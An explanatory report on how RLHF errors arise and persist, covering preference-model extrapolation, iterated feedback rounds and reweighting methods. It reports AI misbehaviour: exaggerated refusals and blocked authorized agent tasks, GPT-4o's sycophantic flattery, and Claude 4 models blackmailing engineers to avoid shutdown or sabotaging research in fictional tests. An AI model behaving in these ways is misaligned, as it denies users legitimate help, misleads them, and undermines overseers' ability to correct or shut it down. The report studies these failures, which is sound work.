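The measurements of the human raters remain valid. The raters judged the outputs of some trained policies much less accurately than those of the starting policies, so a check of the raters before training would have been a poor guide to their later accuracy. It is much less certain how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. In the equation above, label error can grow as the policy changes, even if the raters and their instructions stay the same.

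### When no one compares a refusal with a better answer

A gap in Anthropic's 2022 harmlessness data affected the policy, even though most of the labels may have been accurate. Workers chose the more harmful response at every turn, so the data after the first turn gave the preference model little evidence of what a good answer to a harmful request looks like. The policy could therefore score very well just by replying "I can't answer that."

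Later rounds of data collection did little to fill the gap:

| Source of the compared responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The initial model with best-of-n | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Policies trained by reinforcement learning | 22,000 | 0 |

Earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated answers to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues compared policy scores with the scores of responses in the comparison data. Harmlessness scores had reached the upper tail of the data, where few responses had been compared, while helpfulness scores were still well within its range. They concluded that they had optimized harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough.

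This can happen even when the labels are correct. A refusal is less harmful than instructions for robbing a bank, but workers had rarely compared a refusal with something better, such as an answer that explains why the request is harmful and tries to dissuade the user. The preference model had to extrapolate from comparisons between bad answers and less bad ones.

Fresh labels would have exposed this problem only if workers had answered a different question. They might still have judged refusals favorably when asked which response was more harmful, but could have marked a repeated suggestion of therapy as unhelpful if asked which response was better overall. The instructions can therefore determine whether an error appears to come from the labels or from extrapolation.

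The researchers partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, although traces of the exaggerated answers remained. The new mix reduced how often training rewarded refusals, but it gave the preference model no evidence about better refusals. The researchers suspect that the large share of helpfulness prompts is also why, during later training, the policy's own probabilities didn't get better at distinguishing the preferred response in harmlessness pairs.

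The researchers planned to have workers choose the best response to harmful requests, which would address the gap directly but can introduce label errors. In early trials, some workers got confused when they had to provoke harmful behavior while choosing the least harmful response, and often made mistakes.

### Small policies and a large model's responses

Nearly all the responses in Anthropic's comparison data came from models with 52 billion parameters, but the researchers used preference models trained on that data to train policies with as few as 13 million parameters. The smaller policies wrote quite different text from the 52-billion-parameter models from the start, so their responses tended to be out-of-distribution for the preference model.

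The smaller policies were harder to train stably, and Bai and colleagues stopped some runs early. They think the mismatch was the likely cause, but they didn't test this by collecting comparisons of small models' responses. Small models may have been unstable for other reasons.

Despite the mismatch, crowdworkers judged that even policies more than fifty times smaller than the 52-billion-parameter models had improved. This may be because small models make obvious mistakes, such as giving irrelevant or incoherent answers, which a preference model can detect without many training examples. As a weak policy improves, its answers may also become more like those in the comparison data, whereas a strong policy is more likely to move away from the data. Success with small policies is therefore weak evidence that a preference model will remain reliable for a stronger one.

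Training each policy with a smaller preference model matched to its size didn't help, since the resulting policies eventually scored poorly on the largest preference model. That score isn't fully independent, because the largest preference model resembled the one used to train the comparison policies. The smaller preference models were also trained on large models' responses, so the experiment changed their size but left the gap in their data.

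### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says the user ratings probably amplified the problem because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

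Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard test sets, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. But some expert testers reported that its behavior felt slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided that the favorable results outweighed the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

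Most of the error probably lay in what users rewarded. The live comparison was similar to collecting new labels from the raters whose feedback had supplied part of the reward. If the main problem had been a preference model extrapolating badly from users' ratings, those users should have disliked many of the answers it scored highly, but they seemed to approve of them. OpenAI's first statement about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also blames too much focus on short-term feedback. So the labels could accurately record what users liked at the time and still be a poor measure of what was good for them.

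Extrapolation may also have contributed. The live comparison involved few users and relied on aggregate statistics, so it could have missed answers on which their ratings and the reward disagreed. User feedback after the full release helped lead OpenAI to withdraw the update. OpenAI doesn't report how it converted ratings into rewards or how well those rewards predicted users' later choices, so we can't calculate how much each kind of error contributed. The weighting matters too, because user ratings would have done less damage if the primary signal had remained strong.

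OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage, then restored the previous version. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to treating behavior problems as grounds to block a release, even when numerical results look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing. These changes add judgments that don't depend on whether users like an answer at first sight, whereas collecting more thumbs-up ratings could have reinforced the original error.

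### How a rewarded style entered later training data

A policy's habits can pass through its outputs into the training data for the next model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one such habit, a growing tendency to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. With GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

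To find the cause, OpenAI compared outputs for the same tasks with and without creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets examined. OpenAI had wanted playful language, but the reward also favored a particular kind of it. OpenAI doesn't say whether this reward came from a preference model or another kind of grader, so it's unclear whether the mistake began with labels or with extrapolation.

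OpenAI applied the reward only when the prompt requested the Nerdy personality, but the habit then spread to other prompts. As creature words became more common in the Nerdy samples, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the request. The policy's generalization caused this error. Even a perfectly accurate reward for Nerdy responses could not have directly prevented a style from spreading to prompts where that reward didn't apply.

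Errors can also pass between stages when a model's outputs are reused as training data. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI, training rewarded using these words, the policy wrote more examples containing them, and some of those became demonstrations for later training. Supervised fine-tuning would then make the words more likely before any new reward was applied, and the loop could repeat. GPT-5.5 used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never released that model with the Nerdy personality.

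These findings make the explanation plausible, but they don't establish how much of the increase came from generalization during reinforcement learning and how much from reused outputs. OpenAI reports no experiment that removed only one of these two routes.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored creature words, and filtered examples containing them from its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so it added an instruction to its coding product, Codex, to suppress the habit. The instruction reduces the habit in that product without changing what the model learned. Filtering the data addresses the cause more directly, but it was practical because the habit involved a few recognizable words. Unjustified confidence or subtle flattery would be much harder to find, since many examples would look like good answers.

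## What happens on requests that training did not cover?

Reinforcement learning can change a policy's behavior on any request, but it rewards the policy only on the training prompts. Behavior on other requests depends on how the network generalizes, so a policy can score well on every training prompt and still behave badly elsewhere. Even an accurate preference model can't directly prevent this if training never includes the requests where the policy behaves badly.

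### Policies that do equally well on the training prompts

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a language model that fails in this way. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on transcripts of two characters answering multiple-choice questions, each labeled "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the reverse. After fine-tuning, the model answered as each character about half the time.

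They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, but only on questions with label A. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%. On the same questions with label B, it fell from 40% to zero, because the model now almost always answered as Alice. The reward was accurate and would have penalized every refusal under label B if training had included that label.

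A simple model explains the result. Suppose the language model is a mixture of fixed policies, where policy $i$ has weight $w_i = e^{\eta_i}/\sum_j e^{\eta_j}$ and earns an average reward of $r_i$ on the training prompts. Gradient ascent on the total reward changes the parameters $\eta_i$ at the rate

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar r), \qquad \bar r = \sum_j w_j r_j$$

Policies that earn less than the best one on the training prompts eventually lose all their weight. The equation doesn't include how any policy behaves on other prompts. If two policies tie for the highest reward, the one that started with more weight pulls further ahead. For example, if two policies are equally good in chat but one of them misuses tools, training on chat will favor whichever started with more weight.

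Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately put the refusals into the transcripts, so their experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model. But they found the same pattern in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The pattern also appeared when the two groups of questions came from different datasets instead of carrying labels.

Earlier training can also determine how a less artificial model generalizes. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of the models' intended behavior, then applied alignment fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents described.

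### From chat to agentic tasks

Many models now work as agents, calling tools and carrying out long tasks with little supervision. In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this largely to a gap in training. The vast majority of the data meant to make Claude 4 helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary chat data for RLHF, with no agentic tool use. The researchers say this had been enough for models used mainly for chat. They think that in agentic tests the model fell back on expectations from pretraining, including from stories about badly behaved AI.

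They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in scenarios that gave it an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then fine-tuned it on different datasets:

| Additional supervised training | Size (tokens) | Misbehavior, average of three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
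| Similar scenarios in which the model also discusses its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Chats advising users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The chats in the last row complicate the explanation. They involved no tools, and the user faced the dilemma instead of the model, yet they helped as much as a dataset 28 times the size built from scenarios resembling the tests. Chat training can therefore carry over to agentic tasks, depending on what it teaches. The rate was 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of Claude's intended values.

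The preference model was also unreliable in this setting. Kutasov and colleagues tried using its scores to select the good responses for the second row, but the result was worse than 15%. They think the preference model was poorly calibrated about appropriate behavior in agentic scenarios. So adding these scenarios to RLHF might not have been enough, because it could have rewarded the wrong answers.

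They also broadened the mix of prompts used in reinforcement learning by adding tool definitions and more varied system prompts (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) to chats containing harmful requests. They left the user's message unchanged. The tools were never useful for the request, but including these prompts still made behavior on the agentic tests improve faster. They call the reduction in misbehavior substantial in the post's introduction, but describe the improvement as small but significant in the results section.

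Training on scenarios similar to the tests helped less than the test results suggested. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

The evidence that missing coverage caused the original problem is weaker than the evidence that better data reduced it. Kutasov and colleagues argue against other causes by noting that misbehavior declined during reinforcement learning, even without their improvements. But that run used only environments aimed at harmlessness, so it can't rule out that training on coding or other skills had contributed to the misbehavior. Most of their comparisons also used supervised fine-tuning instead of RLHF, and the tests cover a few fictional situations.

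Another approach is to collect comparisons of agentic work itself. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) describes training three small models on preferences between complete records of an agent's actions. On benchmarks unlike the training data, harmful behavior fell by up to 50%. The models also check each plan for safety before acting, so the comparisons may account for only part of the improvement.

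### RLHF and supervised fine-tuning on unfamiliar prompts

Failures like these don't mean that RLHF generalizes worse than other training. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared supervised fine-tuning, best-of-16 and RLHF using models with 7 billion parameters. They trained some models to summarize Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. They trained others to follow instructions and tested them on two unfamiliar sets of requests. GPT-4 compared each response with a reference answer.

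RLHF beat supervised fine-tuning on every test. But on news articles and the easier set of unfamiliar requests, both methods' performance fell by about the same amount relative to familiar prompts. RLHF's performance fell much less only on the harder set, which consisted of instructions with several steps. Most of its advantage on unfamiliar prompts was therefore already present on familiar ones.

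The news test also helps separate the policy's errors from the preference model's. The preference model's accuracy was 75.8% on Reddit summaries and 71.6% on news summaries, but people also agree less often about the news summaries, so the preference model may not have become worse. Best-of-16 still lost as much quality as supervised fine-tuning, because even a good preference model can only choose among the summaries the policy produces, and those had become worse.

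The advantage of RLHF on news may depend partly on the judge. On 25 news articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF summary to the reference 24% of the time and the supervised model's summary 8% of the time. Human judges preferred each of them to the reference 30% of the time. With so few articles, these results could be due to chance.

RLHF also made the policy's answers less varied. When Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of the same post, the RLHF policy's were much more alike in wording and meaning than the supervised model's. Its summaries of different posts were slightly more alike too. A stronger KL penalty, which should keep the policy closer to the supervised model, lowered both quality and variety. Less variety matters for coverage because it gives labelers fewer kinds of answer to compare.

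In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested a larger change of subject by applying the same RLHF to models they had already fine-tuned on Python. Neither the comparisons nor the reinforcement learning prompts contained much code. The larger models became modestly better at a programming test, and the smaller ones became worse. Adding a couple of examples to the prompt of the model without RLHF worked slightly better than RLHF did. RLHF probably made the model better at following instructions, as the researchers suggest, without teaching it much about code.

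Recent theory explains good generalization only under strong assumptions. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) proves an error bound that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for n training examples, so four times as much data halves it. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features and that the data cover those features well. A team that doesn't know its coverage can't check the second assumption.

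### Training for the worst mix of prompts

If a team can't predict how requests will change, it can train for the worst change within some limit. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, set this limit with the total variation distance, which is the share of probability one has to move to turn one distribution into another. At a limit of ρ = 0.2, the method guards against every distribution that differs from the training data in at most 20% of its weight. The preference model then minimizes its loss on the worst of these distributions:

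$$\min_r \;\max_{D:\; d_{\mathrm{TV}}(D,\,D_{\text{train}}) \le \rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l) \sim D}\big[-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Policy training works the same way, maximizing the usual KL-penalized objective on the worst distribution of prompts.

The algorithm changes the weights of the pairs in each batch. In a batch of ten, each pair normally has a weight of 0.1. At ρ = 0.2, the weights of the two pairs with the lowest loss drop to zero, and the weight of the pair with the highest loss rises to 0.3. This helps if users start asking more questions of a kind that is rare in the data, but it can't help if that kind is absent, because reweighting doesn't add labels. The algorithm may also give extra weight to mislabeled pairs, since a good preference model has a high loss on those.

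Mandal and colleagues trained a preference model with 2 billion parameters on 400,000 comparisons and tested it on *RewardBench*. Accuracy, averaged over five runs, was as follows:

| Limit ρ | Difficult chat | Reasoning | Average of all four categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 45.0% | 66.8% | 72.3% |
| 0.1 | 44.3% | 68.9% | 72.7% |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 71.4% | 72.9% |
| 0.4 | 33.5% | 52.1% | 61.0% |
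| 1.0 | 32.3% | 44.7% | 46.4% |

At ρ = 0.2, reasoning improved by 4.6 points but difficult chat fell by 2.5, and the average gain of 0.6 could be due to chance. Larger limits made the results much worse. At ρ = 1, the method guards against every possible distribution, so it puts all the weight in each batch on the worst pair. Results at this setting also varied widely between runs. One run scored at least 70.9% on every type of reasoning task, but the average for reasoning over five runs was 44.7%.

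The method also gave small gains for policies. With DPO, the score on one unfamiliar test rose from 61.1 to 64.4 at ρ = 0.4. On another, it rose from 69.2 to 70.6 at ρ = 0.8 but fell to 64.5 at ρ = 1. The best limit ρ therefore depends on the shift, which the team doesn't know. If the team guards against extreme shifts that never occur, its model will do worse on ordinary requests.

### Detecting unfamiliar requests

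A team can also try to recognize unfamiliar requests after deployment and handle them separately. Bai and colleagues tested a detector that uses a language model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading a prompt. They recorded a vector of activations $v$ for each prompt in their helpfulness data, and computed the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the activations vary together. A new prompt gets the score

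$$s(v) = (v-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(v-\mu) \;-\; (v-\mu)^\top \Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{-1}(v-\mu)$$

where $\Sigma_{\text{diag}}$ keeps only the variance of each activation. The first term, called the Mahalanobis distance, is large when a prompt's activations are unusual compared with the data. The second subtracts the part that comes from treating each activation separately.

For example, suppose two activations each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. A prompt with activations (1, 1) fits that correlation. Its terms are about 1 and 2, so it scores about −1. A prompt with activations (1, −1) goes against the correlation, so its terms are 20 and 2 and it scores 18, even though neither activation is unusual by itself.

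Bai and colleagues tested whether the detector could distinguish helpfulness prompts from prompts crowdworkers had written to provoke harmful behavior. Without any harmful examples, the best version reached an AUROC of about 0.85 (chance is 0.5). With ten, it reached 0.94. The examples mattered more than model size. With ten examples, a 13-million-parameter model reached 0.86, slightly better than the 52-billion-parameter model without any.

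Without harmful examples, the detector measures only how much a prompt differs from the helpfulness data. It can therefore catch kinds of harm that no one has listed, but it could also flag a harmless request in a rare language or about an obscure hobby, and a harmful request phrased like an ordinary one could pass. The two sets of prompts also came from different crowdworker tasks, so the detector may have learned differences in style or topic that wouldn't appear in real users' requests.

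Even with an AUROC of 0.94, many rejections could be wrong. If the scores of harmless and harmful requests were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that rejected 10% of the harmless requests would catch about 82% of the harmful ones. If one request in a hundred were harmful, about 92% of the rejected requests would be harmless.

Caution can also keep agents from completing many tasks they are authorized to do. *AgentBoundary* (2026) describes a test with 4,000 tasks that varies how risky a task looks separately from whether the agent has permission to do it. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of unauthorized actions that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of authorized tasks that looked risky.

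A team can avoid much of this problem by using the detector to choose requests for human review instead of rejecting them. The team would still need suitable prompts to compute $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ from. With an off-the-shelf preference model, it may have only the prompts it used to train the policy with reinforcement learning. The detector could then find requests unlike those prompts, but not necessarily requests for which labelers never compared answers.

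## Does collecting fresh comparisons correct the errors?

Fresh comparisons can correct a preference model's errors about the responses the current policy gives. They help much less with errors about responses the policy no longer gives, and they can't correct mistakes that all the raters share. The best evidence with human labels is still a 2022 experiment. Later studies mostly use small models and simulated labelers.

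### Why unlimited labels on old responses may not be enough

Collecting more comparisons of the first policy's responses may not fix bad extrapolation, however many are collected. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain why in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their argument applies when no setting of the preference model's parameters reproduces human judgment exactly. Training then finds the best approximation for the first policy's responses, but a different approximation would usually suit a later policy's responses better.

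Suppose an answer of $x$ hundred words has a true score of $4x - x^2$, so quality peaks at 200 words, and the preference model can only learn a straight line. Labelers compare answers of 50 to 150 words. Longer answers are better in this range, so the best-fitting line rises by about 2 points per hundred words. More labels in the same range make the estimate of that slope more precise, but the model still scores longer answers higher. If the policy starts with 100-word answers and training pushes it to 400 words, the true score falls from 3 to 0.

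If labelers now compare answers of 250 to 350 words, the best-fitting line falls by about 2 points per hundred words, and the next round of training shortens the answers. But the new line is wrong about short answers, and training on it would shorten those too. A preference model limited to a straight line is accurate only near its latest data, so developers have to keep collecting comparisons as the policy changes.

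In general, let $L_\pi(r)$ be the loss of preference model $r$ on comparisons between responses from the current policy $\pi$. Let $r^\circ$ be the model that fits the first policy's responses best, and $r^*$ the one that fits the current policy's responses best. By definition,

$$L_\pi(r^\circ) \ge L_\pi(r^*)$$

and the two are usually equal only before the policy has changed. Unlimited labels on the first policy's responses lead to $r^\circ$, so reinforcement learning may miss the best policy even with unlimited training.

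A preference model that could also learn curves would avoid the problem in the example, because unlimited comparisons of short answers would identify the right curve at every length. Large networks may be flexible enough that a shortage of data matters more than limits on what they can learn. Whether the problem is too little data or too little flexibility, comparisons of the current policy's responses provide evidence about the kind of responses the model has to score.

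### Anthropic's weekly rounds

Anthropic's 2022 project, described by Bai and colleagues, collected such comparisons over about five weeks. Each round had three steps:

1. Deploy the best available policy and have crowdworkers compare its responses.
2. Mix the new comparisons with the earlier ones and train new preference models on the combined data.
3. Train a new policy against the new preference model, deploy it, and repeat.

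The researchers wanted more comparisons between good responses because their preference models were less accurate when both responses in a pair had high scores. They thought this was partly because the data contained few such pairs. A policy trained to score well should produce more high-scoring pairs.

The data did change in this way. The final preference model scored responses from best-of-n higher than those from the initial model, and responses from the reinforcement learning policies higher still. It was trained on all three kinds of data, so its scores aren't an independent measure of quality. Its accuracy on held-out pairs was 74% for responses from the initial model, 70% for best-of-n and 67% for the reinforcement learning policies. The newest pairs were therefore the hardest for the model to judge, even though it had trained on similar ones.

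Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies from the weekly rounds to earlier ones, but those policies also had about 20% more comparison data and better training settings. The researchers therefore ran a controlled comparison of two 52-billion-parameter policies, each trained with its own preference model. They trained one preference model on about 44,000 comparisons of the initial model's responses, and the other on the same number split equally among the initial model, best-of-n and the trained policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed data, so the improvement didn't come just from having more comparisons.

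The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of on-policy comparisons, though. Only a third of the mixed data came from policies trained by reinforcement learning, and each run drew many of its training prompts from its own comparison data. The researchers also suspect that the crowdworkers' judgments improved during the project, so the later labels may have been more accurate. The weekly rounds collected no harmlessness comparisons, so they couldn't correct the exaggerated refusals described earlier.

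For Llama 2 in 2023, Meta also collected new comparisons using the latest version of the model before each round of training, because a preference model's accuracy can fall quickly on responses unlike those it was trained on.

### Responses the policy stops giving

In Casper and colleagues' formal description of RLHF, people judge examples that the policy generates, so the policy determines which errors new labels can reveal. If the preference model scores a kind of response too high, the policy produces it more often and labelers see it. Good responses that the model scores too low become rarer, and labelers may never see the examples that would correct the score.

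For example, suppose the starting policy gives short answers 5% of the time and all answers are equally good, but the preference model scores short ones one point too low. At β = 0.1, the exact solution to the RLHF objective divides the odds of a short answer by about 22,000, so the new policy gives about two short answers per million. Among 20,000 new pairs sampled from it, the expected number comparing a short answer with a longer one is only 0.1. If the preference model had instead scored short answers one point too high, 99.9% of the new answers would be short, and about 34 pairs would compare the two kinds.

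Developers can avoid much of this loss by pairing each response from the starting policy with one from the new policy. If the preference model underrates short answers, about 1,000 of the 20,000 pairs include one. If it overrates them, about 19,000 pairs compare a short answer with a longer one.

Bai and colleagues deployed policy snapshots from different rounds and different points in training to restore some of the variety that reinforcement learning removes. But this can't supply a good kind of answer that none of the policies ever gave.

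Whether repeated rounds reduce or enlarge an error depends on how much of it survives each round. A simple illustration is

$$\text{error next round} = a \times \text{error now} + b$$

where $b$ is the new error that each round adds, for instance from raters' mistakes, and $a$ is the effect of the current error on the next round. Take $b = 0.1$ and no initial error. If $a = 0.5$, retraining removes half the existing error each time, and the error settles at 0.2. If $a = 1.2$, the error reaches 0.74 after five rounds and 2.6 after ten. This could happen if a bad preference model led the policy to produce comparisons that made the next preference model worse. These values are invented, and a real pipeline has many errors that can grow or shrink at different rates.

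### Which choices helped over four rounds

In Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, the researchers tested repeated rounds with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human labelers. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy for four rounds, collecting labels for 1,000 prompts in each, and varied three choices:

| Choice | What worked best | What they compared it with |
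|---|---|---|
| Comparison data | All rounds pooled | The latest round alone, or a sample from all rounds that stayed the same size |
| Preference model | No clear winner at 70 million parameters | The latest model, the average or minimum score of all the models, or one model with averaged weights |
| Starting policy | The original supervised model | The previous round's policy, or a blend of its weights with those of its own starting point |

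The policies from the first round overoptimized severely, and their gold scores fell below the starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. The penalty was very weak, only 0.02 points at 200 nats. After four rounds with restarts from the supervised model, gold scores stayed positive at high divergences, whichever way the researchers combined the data.

This improvement occurred even when each preference model learned only from the latest 1,000 comparisons, so newer responses helped without more data. Pooling the rounds helped further, especially between 50 and 200 nats. But the pooled dataset was four times as large by the last round, and the constant-size sample did only slightly better than the latest comparisons alone. Most of the benefit of pooling may therefore have come from having more labels. Earlier comparisons can also preserve evidence about answers the current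 policy no longer gives, but the experiment didn't test this separately.

Policies that had already overoptimized were hard to repair. When training continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy's loss of variety during long training. Blending the policy's weights with those of its starting point produced steady improvement on average but failed in the runs that had overoptimized most. Restarting from the supervised model avoids the problem but discards any useful behavior learned in earlier rounds.

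With larger preference models (160 million parameters), by the fourth round, optimizing the average or minimum score of all the models worked nearly as well as pooling the data. So the combination method matters more for some preference models than others, and results from models this small may not predict what works for current ones.

For most methods, the gains became smaller after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. The average proxy and gold scores got closer with each round, but the mismatch between their full distributions grew again at high KL divergences in every round. Agreement on the average can therefore hide errors among the highest-scoring responses.

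Wolf and colleagues also compare the process to performative prediction, the study of models whose predictions change the data they later learn from. A preference model is performatively stable if training a policy against it, collecting new comparisons and retraining would return the same preference model. Theorems guarantee steady progress toward such a model if the loss has a suitable shape and a small change in the preference model changes the data only slightly. This is similar to having $a$ below 1 in the illustration. In reinforcement learning, a small change in scores can greatly change the policy, so the guarantee generally doesn't apply.

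Stability wouldn't guarantee a good policy either. If a preference model scores a good answer so low that the policy never gives it, retraining the preference model on the policy's responses could produce the same scores every time.

### Choosing comparisons deliberately

The rounds described so far collect comparisons of whatever the policies write. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) study how to choose responses that would teach the preference model more. They argue that a fixed dataset is rarely enough, because existing methods would need it to cover all prompts and responses evenly.

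Their theory assumes that the true score is a weighted sum of known features, with a KL penalty in the objective. For two responses whose features differ by a vector $z$, one can then measure the uncertainty about which is better as

$$u(z) = \sqrt{z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z}$$

where $\Sigma$ adds up $zz^\top$ over the pairs that labelers have already compared. Suppose they have compared 100 pairs that differ by one unit in length and nothing else, and one pair that differs by one unit in its use of sources. The uncertainty is 0.1 for length and 1 for sources. Another comparison about length would lower the first figure only to 0.0995, while another about sources would lower the second to 0.71.

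Exploration uses two policies. The main policy aims for high scores under the current preference model. A second, the enhancer, supplies responses whose quality relative to the main policy's is uncertain, and people compare the two policies' responses. Xiong and colleagues prove that RLHF can benefit from such exploration. Unlike ordinary sampling from the latest policy, it could bring back an underrated response, because the response's quality is still uncertain when few people have compared it.

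The formula is hard to apply to a language model, whose features change during training and may not represent a new flaw. The practical versions therefore use variants of the main policy as the enhancer. These versions did better than ordinary DPO in the researchers' experiments, but ordinary DPO collects no new data, so the result is better evidence for collecting new comparisons than for choosing them deliberately. Deliberate exploration also requires labelers to spend time on some responses that turn out to be bad.

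### Reweighting old comparisons

New human labels are slow and expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues tried to correct the preference model with the comparisons they already had. Their method, importance weighting, counts a pair more heavily if the current policy is likely to give its responses. With $w(x,y)$ as the density ratio between the current policy $\pi$ and the process $\mu$ that produced the data, and $\ell$ as the usual Bradley-Terry loss on a pair,

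$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\ell(x,y_w,y_l)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[w(x,y_w)\,w(x,y_l)\,\ell(x,y_w,y_l)\big]$$

The left side is the loss on comparisons of the current policy's responses, which no one has collected. The right side uses only the old comparisons. The probability that labelers prefer one response to the other cancels because it doesn't depend on which policy wrote the responses.

The method alternates between retraining the preference model with these weights and training the policy for a further 100,000 samples. A gold model supplied the labels and judged how often the policy's answers beat the reference answers:

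| Task and model | Standard reinforcement learning | Two rounds with reweighting | Three rounds with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

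The first row averages three runs and the others report one. Three rounds took about 19% longer than standard training.

Exact weights are impractical for long answers, so these gains don't show that reweighting works well. If the current policy makes each token of two 100-token responses 10% more likely, the weight of that pair is about 190 million. A single label could then outweigh the rest of the dataset. The error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove grows in proportion to the largest possible weight, so if that weight is ten times as large, the same guarantee requires about a hundred times as many comparisons.

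To keep the variance down, they raised the weights to the power of 0.001, which turns 190 million into 1.02. They also capped the ratio at 10 before this step, so no pair in the main experiments could count more than about 1.002 times as much as one with a ratio of 1. Weights could fall further than they could rise, but even a pair $e^{100}$ times less likely under the current policy would count only about 10% less. The correction was therefore weaker than the one in the formula.

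The method also updated the reference policy in the KL penalty to the latest policy after each round. In one set of runs with the 1-billion-parameter model, standard training won 59.6% of comparisons. Updating the reference policy while keeping the original preference model raised this to 67.5%, and the full two-round method reached 68.6%. That 1.1-point difference is well within the variation between runs, so most of the two-round gain probably came from updating the reference policy. A third round raised the win rate to 71.7%. Weakening the penalty in standard training also helped, but less than the full method did.

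A toy problem in which the policy chose only two numbers provides better evidence for the weights themselves. Standard training stalled, while retraining with unflattened weights came close to the best policy in three rounds. Density ratios are much easier to handle for two numbers than for answers with a hundred tokens.

Importance weighting also requires the probability with which each compared response was originally generated, which teams often can't calculate. Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO), a variant of DPO, uses the current policy's probability alone, which is correct only if the original process produced every response equally often. In Ackermann and colleagues' main experiments, WPO did better than DPO in three of six settings and worse in the other three.

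Even exact weights can't replace judgments that were never collected. In the straight-line example, putting all the weight on pairs of answers near 150 words would reduce the slope from about 2 points per hundred words to 1. The preference model would still reward length, because no comparison included an answer long enough to show that quality eventually falls.

### Replacing the labeler with the model's own scores

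Another substitute is to sample new responses and label them automatically. RLP-SPG, for example, draws ten responses to each prompt and groups those with the same meaning. If one group is large enough, the method treats a response from that group as better than one from another group. It thus rewards the policy's most common answer, even if that answer is wrong. In a reimplementation by Ackermann and colleagues, RLP-SPG did worse than standard reinforcement learning in three of four settings.

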